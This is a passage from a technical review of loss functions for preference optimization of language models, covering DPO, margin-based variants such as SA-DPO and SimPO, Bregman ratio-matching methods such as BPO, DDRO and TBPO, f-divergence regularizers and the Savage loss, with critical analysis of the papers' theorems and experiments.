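2. Some function in $H$ ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest possible error is zero. The function with equal scores produces a tie, which counts as an error here, so its error is 100%.
3. The tied function has loss $f(0)$, and no function in $H$ has a loss below $f(\varepsilon)$. Its excess loss is therefore at most $f(0)-f(\varepsilon)$. For the logistic loss and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 0.005.
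4. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the excess loss goes to zero, but the error stays at 100%. Any bound that holds for all data must therefore allow an error of 100% even when the excess loss is almost zero.

The convention for ties isn't essential, because a function that ranks the pair wrongly by less than $\varepsilon$ leads to the same conclusion.

In this proof, the *excess* loss vanishes, but the logistic loss itself stays near 0.69, its value at the start of training. The proof therefore doesn't support the claim in Mohri and Zhong's abstract that a model can reach zero loss and still rank badly. In fact, a logistic loss near zero guarantees that the model ranks nearly all pairs correctly. The theorem is consistent with Wills and colleagues' bound on preference accuracy. That bound measures excess loss against unrestricted margins, so the excess here is about 0.69, which is too large to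 guarantee any accuracy.

The worst case is a pair of responses that the model can barely tell apart but on which all annotators agree. If annotators are nearly indifferent too, misranking the pair does little harm. With a 51% majority, it lowers accuracy on that pair from 51% to 49%. Two solutions to a math problem that differ in one digit are more worrying, because the texts are almost identical but only one is correct.

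The theorem also requires a fixed limit on how far apart the model can score certain pairs. Mao and colleagues show that networks satisfy this if there is a fixed cap on how fast their output changes with their input. But Mohri and Zhong also prove that the problem disappears on a finite dataset if the preferences are unanimous and consistent, the model can rank every pair correctly, and it can scale up its logits (the raw outputs that determine its probabilities) without limit. This last condition conflicts with the theorem's fixed limit, since unlimited scaling would eventually push any nonzero score difference past $\varepsilon$. Fine-tuning a language model falls between the two cases, because its scores have no fixed limit but regularization and a limited number of steps keep the margins finite.

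An experiment with images suggests that close pairs need not do serious harm. Mao and colleagues trained a network with the exponential loss to order CIFAR-10 images by class label. They tested it on 10,000 random pairs, letting it abstain on pairs closer than a chosen threshold. No pairs were closer than 0.3. About 7% were closer than 0.7, and the reported losses imply an error rate of roughly 11% on those pairs, compared with 8% on the rest. Preference data may contain a larger share of close pairs, since both responses answer the same prompt.

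### Requiring a margin

Mohri and Zhong's first fix is to consider only models that separate every pair by at least some scaled margin $\gamma$. For the logistic loss, the excess error is then at most the excess loss divided by $\gamma$, again apart from the correction terms. But a continuous network can't meet this condition if its preference between two responses reverses as the prompt varies continuously, because the margin has to pass through zero.

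They therefore put the requirement in the loss, replacing $f(x)$ with $f(x-\gamma)$. If the model misranks a pair, then $x\le0$, and a non-increasing loss is at least $f(-\gamma)$. The average shifted loss divided by $f(-\gamma)$ is thus an upper bound on the ranking error. Apart from the correction terms, this gives

$$\text{excess error}\;\le\;\frac{\text{excess shifted loss}}{f(-\gamma)}+A_\gamma.$$

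The last term, $A_\gamma$, is the lowest shifted loss that $H$ can reach on each pair, averaged over pairs and divided by $f(-\gamma)$, minus the corresponding lowest ranking error. It is large when the model can't reach the required margin. In the one-pair example with $\gamma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $A_\gamma$ is at least 0.994, so the bound still allows an error of almost 100%. The shift therefore doesn't solve the case that motivated it, and Mohri and Zhong's conclusion that a margin is necessary and sufficient is too strong. $A_\gamma$ vanishes for models that can rank every pair and scale their scores freely, but on finite data the ordinary logistic loss already works for these models.

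The shift has no effect for the exponential loss, because $e^{-(x-\gamma)}=e^\gamma e^{-x}$. The constant factor $e^\gamma$ cancels from the bound and doesn't change which policy is optimal.

For several other losses, a uniform shift is the same as a smaller $\beta$. The hinge loss gives

$$\max(0,\,1+\gamma-\beta\rho)=(1+\gamma)\,\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\beta}{1+\gamma}\,\rho\Big),$$

and the same factoring works for the squared loss. A developer who tunes $\beta$ for SLiC or IPO therefore gains no new optimal policies from a uniform margin.

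For the logistic loss, the match is only approximate. A shift of $\gamma$ lowers the curvature ratio from $\tfrac12$ to $1/(1+e^\gamma)$, so near the reference policy a shift of 0.7 acts like reducing $\beta$ by a third. With unlimited data, a shift of 1 raises the best scaled margin from 0.41 to 0.73 for a 60% majority, and from 2.20 to 3.10 for a 90% majority. No single change in $\beta$ reproduces both increases.

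### Left tails and limited capacity

If a model can't produce a scaled margin above some capacity $K$, a required margin $\gamma>K$ is out of reach on every pair. Mohri and Zhong compare losses in this situation by their *margin-capacity profile*:

$$\frac{f(K-\gamma)}{f(-\gamma)}.$$

This is the smallest value the bound on ranking error can take when every pair has the largest possible margin. Both arguments are negative, so the profile depends on the left tail of the loss. Losses that rise faster on the left have lower profiles. Mohri and Zhong rank the cubic hinge loss, $\max(0,1-x)^3$, ahead of the squared loss, and the squared loss ahead of the logistic loss. The table gives exact values for $K=1$ and adds the exponential loss, which they do not rank.

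| Loss | Profile at $\gamma=2$ | Profile at $\gamma=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Squared | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Cubic hinge | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Exponential | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Mohri and Zhong's formula for the profiles of the polynomial losses approaches 1 as $\gamma$ grows, so larger margins weaken the guarantee, although they describe these profiles as decaying. The exponential loss has by far the lowest profile at $\gamma=10$, though they find the shift useless for it.

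A lower profile also does not necessarily mean a better model, because the profile measures only how loose the bound is. If every pair has a margin of $K$, the model ranks all of them correctly under any of these losses.

Mohri and Zhong tested the ranking on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data with a required margin of 1. They restricted capacity by training only a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). Final ranking accuracy was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for the squared loss and 99.7% for the cubic hinge loss. Accuracy on new pairs can't exceed the average share of annotators who agree with the majority, so 99.7% would require almost unanimous annotators. The results more likely reflect how quickly each loss fit its training pairs. All three runs used the same learning rate, but with this margin the initial slope is −12 for the cubic hinge and −0.73 for the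 logistic loss. An optimizer such as Adam would cancel much of that difference, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the left tail's shape from that of training speed.

### Margins that depend on the pair

A uniform margin demands the same separation for two paraphrases as for a good and a bad answer. Mohri and Zhong's structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) instead sets the required margin in proportion to the distance between the responses, for instance between their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning:

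$$\log\big(1+e^{-(x-\tau\Delta)}\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance and $\tau$ sets the scale. Their theoretical guarantee applies to a version that divides each pair's loss by its value at $x=0$, a weighting that the SA-DPO objective omits. The method also demands least from pairs like the two math solutions that differ in one digit, where the preference may be strongest.

In a test on 100 pairs of near-identical responses, DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 and SA-DPO reached 0.003. Mohri and Zhong attribute the difference to the relaxed margin. However, ordinary DPO has no required margin to relax, and when $\Delta$ is close to zero the two losses are almost the same. SA-DPO also ended with the larger margin, 6.3 compared with 1.7, so it did the opposite of treating the responses as interchangeable.

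The main comparison included SimPO, which requires a fixed margin and uses no reference policy. Mohri and Zhong trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mixed preference dataset and split the test pairs at the median distance between responses.

| Result on Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, more distant pairs | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Ranking accuracy, closer pairs | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
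| Pairs that reach the target margin | 58.0% | 63.0% | 72.3% |

The differences in accuracy are small but larger than the variation across five runs. On UltraFeedback, with Llama 3 8B, the gap was wider for the most ambiguous fifth of the pairs, where DPO scored 59%, SimPO 65% and SA-DPO 70%. The share of pairs that reach the target margin is weaker evidence, because DPO's loss has no such target. PairRM, a small ranking model, judged generated text for 200 prompts and preferred SA-DPO to DPO in 58.5% of comparisons. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval from about 52% to 65%.

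These SA-DPO results don't test the left-tail ranking, since DPO and SA-DPO both use the logistic loss. They also don't isolate the effect of the pair-dependent margin. Mohri and Zhong scaled SA-DPO's margins to average about 0.7, the fixed margin they had chosen for SimPO, but SimPO also differs from SA-DPO in having no reference policy. They searched over SimPO's margin with $\beta$ fixed at 1 and report no search over $\beta$ for DPO. A fairer test would include DPO with a uniform shift of 0.7 and ordinary DPO with a tuned $\beta$.

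## Preference learning as density-ratio estimation

Tang and colleagues' family of losses comes from classification, but DPO can also be derived from density-ratio estimation, which leads to a different set of losses. With unlimited data and Bradley-Terry preferences, these losses all recover the same margins as DPO at the same $\beta$, so any difference in the trained model must come from limited data, a limited model or the course of training.

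### Measuring the error in a ratio

Density-ratio estimation starts from samples of two distributions and estimates how much more likely each outcome is under one than under the other. Dividing one estimated density by another is unreliable where the denominator is small, so statisticians often fit the ratio directly. For this they need a measure of error, and a common choice is a Bregman divergence. Given a strictly convex function $h$, called the generator, the divergence between a true ratio $a$ and an estimate $b$ is

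$$B_h(a,b)=h(a)-h(b)-h'(b)(a-b).$$

The error is the height of $h$ at $a$ above its tangent line at $b$, so it is zero when $a=b$ and positive otherwise. For $a=0.25$ and $b=1$, the generator $h(R)=(R-1)^2$ gives an error of 0.56, and $h(R)=R\log R-R$ gives 0.40.

In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) apply this measure to preference pairs and call the result Bregman preference optimization (BPO). Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and one of them has chosen A. The *data ratio* is the odds against that choice, $(1-p)/p$. The *model ratio* is $R=e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the scaled margin of A over B. With $p=0.8$, the data ratio is 0.25, and the model ratio is 1 at the start of training, as in the example above.

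If the two ratios agree on every pair, each scaled margin equals the log-odds of the preference, as it does at DPO's optimum. These margins determine the policy, because they fix the ratio between any two responses' probabilities and the probabilities sum to 1.

### Removing the unknown ratio

A preference dataset records choices but not their probabilities, so we cannot compute the data ratio from it. Kim and colleagues eliminate the ratio by swapping the preferred and rejected labels.

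1. Expand the divergence for an observed choice of A. The term $h\big((1-p)/p\big)$ doesn't depend on the model, so training can ignore it. The only other term with the data ratio is $-h'(R)\,(1-p)/p$.
2. Annotators choose A with probability $p$, so this term contributes $-(1-p)\,h'(R)$ to the expected loss. Adding $-h'(R)$ to the loss whenever an annotator chooses B has the same expected effect.
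3. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of $x$ and turns $R$ into $1/R$. If $R$ now stands for the model ratio of whichever choice the annotator made, the added term is $-h'(1/R)$.

The loss for an observed choice is therefore

$$f(x)=R\,h'(R)-h(R)-h'(1/R),\qquad R=e^{-x}.$$

The loss uses the same four log-probabilities as DPO. The generator $h(R)=\tfrac12\big[R\log R-(1+R)\log(1+R)\big]$ recovers DPO. Its derivative is $\tfrac12\big[\log R-\log(1+R)\big]$, so the first two terms of the loss sum to $\tfrac12\log(1+R)$ and the third adds the same amount. The total is $\log(1+R)=\log(1+e^{-x})$, the logistic loss.

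### Other generators as margin losses

The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) and least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), two older methods of ratio estimation, provide more generators. The table gives their losses as functions of the scaled margin, omitting additive constants.

| Method | Generator $h(R)$ | Loss $f(x)$ | Slope at $x=0$ | Convex in $x$ | Bounded below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
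| Logistic (DPO) | $\tfrac12[R\log R-(1+R)\log(1+R)]$ | $\log(1+e^{-x})$ | −1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| KLIEP | $R\log R-R$ | $e^{-x}-x$ | −2 | Yes | No |
| LSIF | $(R-1)^2$ | $e^{-2x}-2e^{x}$ | −4 | Only below 0.23 | No |

These losses share a minimizer because each satisfies the identity $f'(-x)=e^{x}f'(x)$. The slope of the expected loss on a pair is therefore

$$p\,f'(x)-(1-p)\,f'(-x)=f'(x)\,\big[p-(1-p)e^{x}\big].$$

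Since $f'$ is always negative, the expected loss falls until $x$ reaches the log-odds and then rises. This holds for LSIF even where its loss isn't convex. These losses also share DPO's curvature ratio of $\tfrac12$ because their minimizer is the log-odds.

When every label on a pair favors the same response, the logistic loss approaches zero as the margin grows, while the KLIEP loss falls without limit. The slope of the KLIEP loss flattens from its initial value of −2 toward −1, so at large margins the loss resembles $f(x)=-x$, the unweighted objective that Rafailov and colleagues warn can make a model degenerate.

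LSIF goes further, because it pushes the margin up harder as the margin grows. Its second derivative, $4e^{-2x}-2e^{x}$, turns negative above $x=\tfrac13\log2\approx0.23$, which is a margin of 2.3 at $\beta=0.1$. By $x=3$, the slope is −40, ten times its initial size. Kim and colleagues' optimality theorem assumes that every preference probability is strictly positive, which rules out unanimous pairs, but every pair appears unanimous in a dataset with one label per pair.

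The identity also determines which convex losses ratio matching can produce. Any smooth loss that satisfies it and has a negative slope everywhere comes from a generator, found by setting $h''(R)=-f'(x)/(2R^2)$. These losses include the exponential loss at half scale, $e^{-x/2}$, and the Savage loss, which isn't convex. They exclude the squared, truncated squared and hinge losses, whose minimizers aren't the log-odds. Minimizing a ratio-matching loss recovers the true probability through $\sigma(x)$, and statisticians call losses with this property *proper*.

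If the Bradley-Terry model fails, no policy can match every ratio, and the best-fitting policy depends on the generator. In the earlier example, 73% of annotators prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer A to C. DPO predicts 66%, 66% and 80% for these comparisons. LSIF predicts 64%, 64% and 77%, and gives the same policy as DPO with a 15% larger $\beta$.

### Scaling and clipping

KLIEP and LSIF belong to a family called Basu's power divergence, with the generator $(R^{1+\lambda}-R)/\lambda$. KLIEP is the limit as $\lambda$ approaches 0, and LSIF is the case $\lambda=1$. Raising $\lambda$ steepens the initial slope, which is $-2(\lambda+1)$. Kim and colleagues therefore divide the loss by $4(\lambda+1)$, so that every version starts with DPO's slope of $-\tfrac12$. Their *scaled Basu power loss* is

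$$f(x)=\frac14\left[\frac{e^{-(1+\lambda)x}}{1+\lambda}-\frac{e^{\lambda x}}{\lambda}\right].$$

For $\lambda$ between −1 and 0, this loss is convex and stays above zero. At $\lambda=-\tfrac12$, it equals $e^{-x/2}$, the exponential loss from Tang and colleagues' list with $\beta$ halved. For positive $\lambda$, it is unbounded below and stops being convex at some positive margin. The table gives $-f'(x)$, the strength of the push toward a larger margin.

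| Scaled margin $x$ | Logistic | $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ | $\lambda=0$ (KLIEP) | $\lambda=1$ (LSIF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 101 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 5.0 |

A large $\lambda$ thus gives extra weight to pairs that the model ranks by a wide margin, whether correctly or incorrectly.

Scaling alone did not keep training stable, because some gradients became very large when $R$ was small. In their dialogue experiments, Kim and colleagues prevented $R$ from falling below 0.01, which corresponds to a scaled margin of 4.6. With ordinary clipping, the gradient is zero beyond that point, as it would be under a hinge loss. Unanimous pairs therefore stop contributing at a finite margin, which they never do under the unclipped losses. In the Llama experiment described below, Kim and colleagues also capped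 $R$ at 100, which removes the gradient from pairs that the model ranks incorrectly by a scaled margin of more than 4.6.

### Results for BPO

Kim and colleagues compared the losses on Pythia 2.8B, an open model, using Anthropic's HH dialogue data. They trained for one epoch at $\beta=0.1$ with the same learning rate for all methods. For 100 test prompts, GPT-4 compared the model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset, judging every pair in both orders. To measure diversity, they computed the entropy of the model's predictions over five sampled responses per prompt.

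| Loss | Win rate against preferred responses | Win rate against the starting model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.80 |
| KLIEP | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.90 |
| LSIF | 50.5% | 72.5% | 2.91 |
| Scaled Basu power, best $\lambda$ | 57.0% | 77.0% | 3.01 |

With 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The 57.0% is the best result from a sweep over eight values of $\lambda$, at $\lambda=1.2$, whereas DPO had a single setting. In the same sweep, $\lambda=2$ gave 47.0% and $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ gave 48.0%.

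Two pairs of losses in the sweep happen to differ only by a constant factor, so they test how reliable the differences in win rate are. The scaled loss at $\lambda=1$ is the LSIF loss divided by 8, yet it won 56.5% of comparisons and LSIF won 50.5%. At $\lambda=0$, the scaled loss is the KLIEP loss divided by 4, yet it won 53.5% and KLIEP won 48.5%. The constant factor should hardly matter, because RMSprop largely cancels it, as Adam does. These gaps of six and five points therefore reflect noise or side effects of gradient size, and each is more than half of the 8.5-point advantage over DPO.

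Kim and colleagues suggest that a wider spread of margins explains the gain. A smaller $\beta$ might also spread DPO's margins, but they didn't vary $\beta$. Preference training reduced entropy from 3.51 to 2.80 under DPO but only to 3.01 under the scaled Basu power loss, so the higher win rate did not come with less diverse text than DPO's. This difference in entropy is harder to attribute to $\beta$.

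In a summarization test, GPT-J trained with $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ and $\beta=0.5$ won 61.0% of comparisons against the preferred summaries, compared with 47.0% for DPO. That run used the halved exponential loss, which had done no better than DPO on dialogue.

The best-known BPO result is a length-controlled win rate of 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own answers, and the length control corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Kim and colleagues again used $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ but replaced the usual margin with SimPO's, which has no reference policy and averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response. SimPO's required margin doesn't change the optimum of an exponential loss, so here it has an effect only through the clipping limits.

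| Method (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | 33.9% | 32.5% | 29.3% |
| IPO | 46.8% | 42.4% | 36.6% |
| DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% |
| BPO with SimPO's margin | 55.9% | 51.5% | 38.0% |

SimPO is the relevant baseline, because BPO differs from DPO in its margin as well as its loss. BPO's length-controlled gain over SimPO is 2.2 points, and the raw win rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On Arena-Hard, a second benchmark with a GPT-4 judge, BPO's 95% interval of 35.5% to 39.7% includes SimPO's score. Kim and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers.

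A Mistral 7B experiment kept DPO's margin but replaced its loss, again with the halved exponential. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 19.1%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. This is the most direct evidence on that benchmark for the effect of the loss, but the DPO score also came from an earlier paper, so other training settings may have differed.

### Unpaired data

Some feedback consists of single responses marked good or bad, with no comparison between two answers to the same prompt. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, developed a ratio-matching method for such data (DDRO). They assume that the reference policy produced the responses and that annotators approve of the same fraction $t$ for every prompt. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of good and bad responses, then

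$$\pi_{\text{ref}}=t\,p_++(1-t)\,p_-.$$

DDRO trains the policy to match $p_+$ by fitting the ratio $p_-/p_+$. With $u=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, $t=\tfrac12$ and the logistic generator, the loss is $-\log u$ for a good response and $-\log(2-u)$ for a bad one, up to a constant. If the reference policy gives a response with probability 10% and annotators approve of it 80% of the time, its probability under $p_+$ is $0.1\times0.8/0.5$, or 16%. The expected loss is lowest at $u=1.6$, which gives the same 16%.

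Unlike DPO's target, this one contains no $\beta$, and no response can become more than $1/t$ times as likely as before, even if every annotator approves of it. The loss also depends on each response's own probability instead of the margin. A drop in the probability of a good response therefore always raises the loss on that response, whereas a margin loss can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely.

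Higuchi and Suzuki prove that DDRO converges to $p_+$ as the amount of data grows, if the model can represent $p_+$. Their proof relies on the assumption about the reference policy instead of Bradley-Terry or any other model of preferences. Their error bound divides by the square of the smallest nonzero probability that $p_+$ gives any response. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so the bound is too loose to be useful for text.

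The plain loss produced gradient spikes. Higuchi and Suzuki therefore passed each logistic term through $\log\sigma$, which reduces the influence of large losses. This changes the minimizer, so their convergence proof doesn't cover the version they trained.

They tested DDRO on three Pythia models and LLaMA 7B, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. When they split DPO's preference pairs into separate good and bad responses, DDRO's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 4 to 8 points higher than DPO's on all four models. On unpaired data, it trailed KTO, an earlier method for such data, by 14 to 15 points, which they describe as a slight gap. DDRO did better than KTO on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. They used the learning rates from the original papers for DPO and KTO, and KTO's was ten times DDRO's, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the loss.

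### Safety labels

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, extended BPO to data in which annotators also mark each response as safe or unsafe. They subtract a penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be 1 if the preferred or rejected response is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The model ratio becomes

$$R=e^{-(x+C(s_w-s_l))},$$

and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. If the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is not, the loss is $f(x-C)$, which shifts the required margin up by $C$. With the logistic generator, this is SafeDPO, an earlier method that had introduced the shift as a heuristic.

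The penalty excludes unsafe responses reliably only if $C$ is large, but a large $C$ makes the gradients unstable. Nguyen and colleagues therefore edit the data first, swapping the labels when annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one and dropping pairs in which both responses are unsafe. The edited labels no longer measure helpfulness alone, so the optimality theorem doesn't directly apply. The edit also means that the safe response wins every comparison with an unsafe one, and on such unanimous pairs the scaled Basu power loss with positive $\lambda$ has no minimum.

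Their main setting is $\lambda=0.2$ and $C=30$. By their formula, a mixed pair, with one safe and one unsafe response, starts with a weight of about $10^{15}$, compared with 0.5 for a pair of safe responses. A limit on the gradient norm keeps the update finite, but the model would learn almost nothing from the other pairs in a batch that contains one mixed pair. The logistic loss would give the mixed pair a weight of 1.

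BSO scored higher than SafeDPO and three other methods on the PKU-SafeRLHF data, using models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. It did so on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as measured by separate reward and cost models. On the smaller model, performance fell when $C$ reached 40 and collapsed when $\lambda$ reached 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues chose both settings from sweeps scored on these same two measures, which favors their method somewhat.

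### Token-level ratios

*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, applies ratio matching to individual tokens. Its method, token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), compares the next token of the preferred response with the next token of the rejected one at every position. The two tokens follow different prefixes, so the normalizing constants in their implicit rewards no longer cancel. A correction $w_t$, which depends only on the prefixes, accounts for the difference. One version estimates $w_t$ with a small added network, and another uses an estimate of the KL divergence at each prefix.

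The theory depends on a token-level preference model. Nguyen and colleagues remove the unknown data ratio by swapping the two tokens while keeping the order of the prefixes fixed. But annotators label only whole responses, so tokens and prefixes can only swap together. The expected loss at each position is then lowest when the corrected token margin equals the log-odds for the whole pair. These log-odds are the scaled margin DPO would give the entire response, so the stated guarantee of token-by-token optimality doesn't follow for the loss used in training.

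TBPO nevertheless did well in their experiments. The table gives the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU and the math problems in GSM8K.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| BPO | 58.3 | 65.7 |
| TBPO with an added network | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO with a KL estimate | 60.7 | 70.5 |

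The BPO row comes from a different group's rerun of the scaled Basu power loss, which scored slightly below DPO on both models. These tests don't measure win rates, so the rerun doesn't contradict the AlpacaEval result. But Nguyen and colleagues also found that BPO, like DPO, made sampled responses more similar to one another, whereas Kim and colleagues had found that BPO produced more diverse responses than DPO.

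### Three places for a convex function

Several similarly named methods generalize DPO with a convex function, but they use it in different parts of the derivation. GPO and BPO change the loss that compares margins with labels, f-DPO changes the regularizer that keeps the policy near the reference, and f-PO changes the distance between the trained policy and its target.

| What the function defines | Methods | Effect on the optimal policy with unlimited data |
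|---|---|---|
| Loss on the margin | GPO, BPO | None if the minimizer stays at the log-odds, as in BPO; otherwise the fitted reward changes |
| Regularizer | f-DPO, chi-squared PO | Changes the policy for a given reward |
| Distance to the target policy | f-PO | None in the full version; the pairwise version can change it |

In f-DPO, the KL penalty becomes an f-divergence, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\varphi(u)]$, with $u=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and $\varphi$ convex. At the optimum, the reward equals $\beta\varphi'(u)$ plus a constant, and the constant cancels within a pair. The loss is still logistic, but its argument is now

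$$\beta\,\big[\varphi'(u_w)-\varphi'(u_l)\big],$$

where $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the values for the preferred and rejected responses. For the usual KL penalty, $\varphi(u)=u\log u$, and this is the ordinary scaled margin.

The derivation requires that $\varphi'$ be invertible and undefined at $u=0$, so that the optimal policy never assigns a response zero probability. The chi-squared divergence alone gives $\varphi'(u)=u-1$, which fails the second condition. Adding a KL term gives $\varphi'(u)=u+\log u$, which satisfies both. Chi-squared preference optimization uses such a regularizer to discourage the policy from putting too much probability on responses that are rare under the reference.

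The example in the background section had three responses with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the KL penalty gives an optimal policy of (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), while the combined penalty gives (0.33, 0.33, 0.34). The rewards are the same in both cases, so changing the generator in BPO could not produce this difference.

On the Pythia dialogue task, Kim and colleagues found a trade-off between entropy and win rate when they varied the regularizer. With the arguments of the KL divergence reversed, f-DPO had an entropy of 3.35 but won only 34.5% of comparisons against the preferred responses. With the chi-squared divergence, it won 53.5% and had an entropy of 2.37. All runs used $\beta=0.1$, but the strength of a given $\beta$ depends on the regularizer, so part of this trade-off may reflect how far each policy moved from the reference policy.

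A developer can change the regularizer and the loss together. Replacing the logistic loss in f-DPO with the scaled Basu power loss raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.5% for the reversed KL divergence and from 52.0% to 55.0% for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. Kim and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ for each divergence, and two of the four did worse than the logistic loss for the reversed KL divergence.

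In its full form, f-PO minimizes an f-divergence between the trained policy and the optimal policy for a fitted reward. Any valid divergence is zero only when the two policies match, so the choice of divergence doesn't change the target. Training requires a separate reward model and an estimate of the normalizing constant. A simpler version for preference pairs avoids both by using the loss $\varphi(\sigma(x))$, which depends only on the margin $x$. Setting $\varphi(q)=-\log q$ gives DPO.

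Other choices of $\varphi$ can move the minimizer of this version that takes less compute. Kim and colleagues show this for the Jeffrey divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, for which the pairwise loss is $-(1-q)\log q$ with $q=\sigma(x)$. Their formula for the optimum can't be right, because it gives a predicted preference of 35% for an evenly split pair, and symmetry requires 50%. Minimizing the expected loss directly gives predicted preferences of 56%, 77% and 93% for majorities of 60%, 90% and 99%. In each case the scaled margin $x$ is between 0.55 and 0.57 times the log-odds of the majority, so with unlimited data this loss gives almost the same policy as DPO with $\beta$ about 1.8 times as large.

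## Losses that are not convex, and noisy labels

Tang and colleagues require a convex loss, but the Savage loss on their list of convex losses isn't convex, and neither are some ratio-matching losses. A convex loss that keeps falling as the margin grows pushes hardest on the pairs that the model ranks worst. This helps if the model is wrong about those pairs but does harm if they are mislabeled.

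### The Savage loss

Let $q=\sigma(x)$ be the model's predicted probability that annotators prefer the chosen response. The logistic loss is $-\log q$, and the Savage loss is the squared error $(1-q)^2$. Its first two derivatives with respect to the scaled margin are

$$f'(x)=-2q(1-q)^2,\qquad f''(x)=2q(1-q)^2(3q-1).$$

The second derivative changes sign at $q=\tfrac13$, which is $x=-\log 2\approx-0.69$. The loss is convex to the right of this point and concave to the left, where it levels off at 1. With $\beta=0.1$, a pair is in the concave region when its unscaled margin is below −6.9.

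The expected loss on a pair still has a single minimum, at the log-odds. This loss equals $(q-p)^2$ plus a constant, where $p$ is the share of annotators who prefer one response and $q$ is the model's prediction of that share. Because $q$ rises with $x$, the loss falls until $x$ reaches the log-odds and rises after that. The same argument works for many pairs at once if the Bradley-Terry model holds and every response has its own adjustable score. Moving all scores in a straight line toward their true values brings every margin closer to its log-odds, which lowers the total expected loss, so there are no false minima. Like the guarantee from convexity, this one doesn't apply to neural networks.

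Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos introduced the loss in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification* (2008). Their version has $2x$ in place of $x$, so its minimizer is half the log-odds, but $\beta$ absorbs this factor of two. They tested their boosting algorithm, SavageBoost, on ten small datasets with varying shares of outliers. On the original data, its average error was 19.2%, compared with 21.0% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss. With 40% contamination, the gap widened to 25.9% versus 31.7%.

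### Proper losses

The Savage loss is named after the statistician L. J. Savage, who studied how to reward forecasters for honest probabilities. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability $q$ of an event and receives a penalty of $\ell_1(q)$ if it happens and $\ell_0(q)$ if it doesn't. The loss is *proper* if announcing the true probability $p$ minimizes the expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if no other announcement achieves that minimum. Log loss and squared error are strictly proper, but absolute error is not. If the event has a 90% chance, announcing 90% gives an expected absolute error of 0.18, while announcing 100% gives 0.10.

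Every proper loss corresponds to a Bregman divergence, the measure of error that BPO applies to ratios. For a fixed announced probability $q$, the expected loss is a straight line in the true probability $p$. The lowest achievable expected loss is a concave curve in $p$, which the line touches at $p=q$. The gap between the line and the curve is the extra expected loss from announcing $q$ when the true probability is $p$. This gap is the Bregman divergence generated by the negative of the curve. For squared error, it is $(p-q)^2$.

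Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos conclude that the convexity of $f$ doesn't matter, because the minimum expected loss is a concave function of the true probability $p$ either way. They are right about which prediction minimizes the expected loss, but convexity can still affect how quickly training reaches it. The slope of the expected loss with respect to $x$ is $q-p$ for the logistic loss and $2q(1-q)(q-p)$ for the Savage loss, where $q$ is the model's predicted probability. If the model predicts 5% and the true probability is 90%, these slopes are −0.85 and −0.08, so gradient descent corrects the error about ten times more slowly under the Savage loss.

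### Pairing any loss with any model of choice

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three components of DPO that a developer can choose independently while the derivation still holds.

| Component | In DPO | General form |
|---|---|---|
| Regularizer, which defines the reward difference | KL divergence | Bregman divergence of a proper loss |
| Model of human choice | Bradley-Terry | $P(A\text{ chosen})=F(u_A-u_B)$, with $F$ strictly increasing |
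| Loss on the reward difference | Logistic | Any strictly decreasing $f$ |

The condition on the regularizer comes from repeated training. If a developer trains again with new rewards, the policy from the last round should be the best starting point. This requirement leads to a proper loss.

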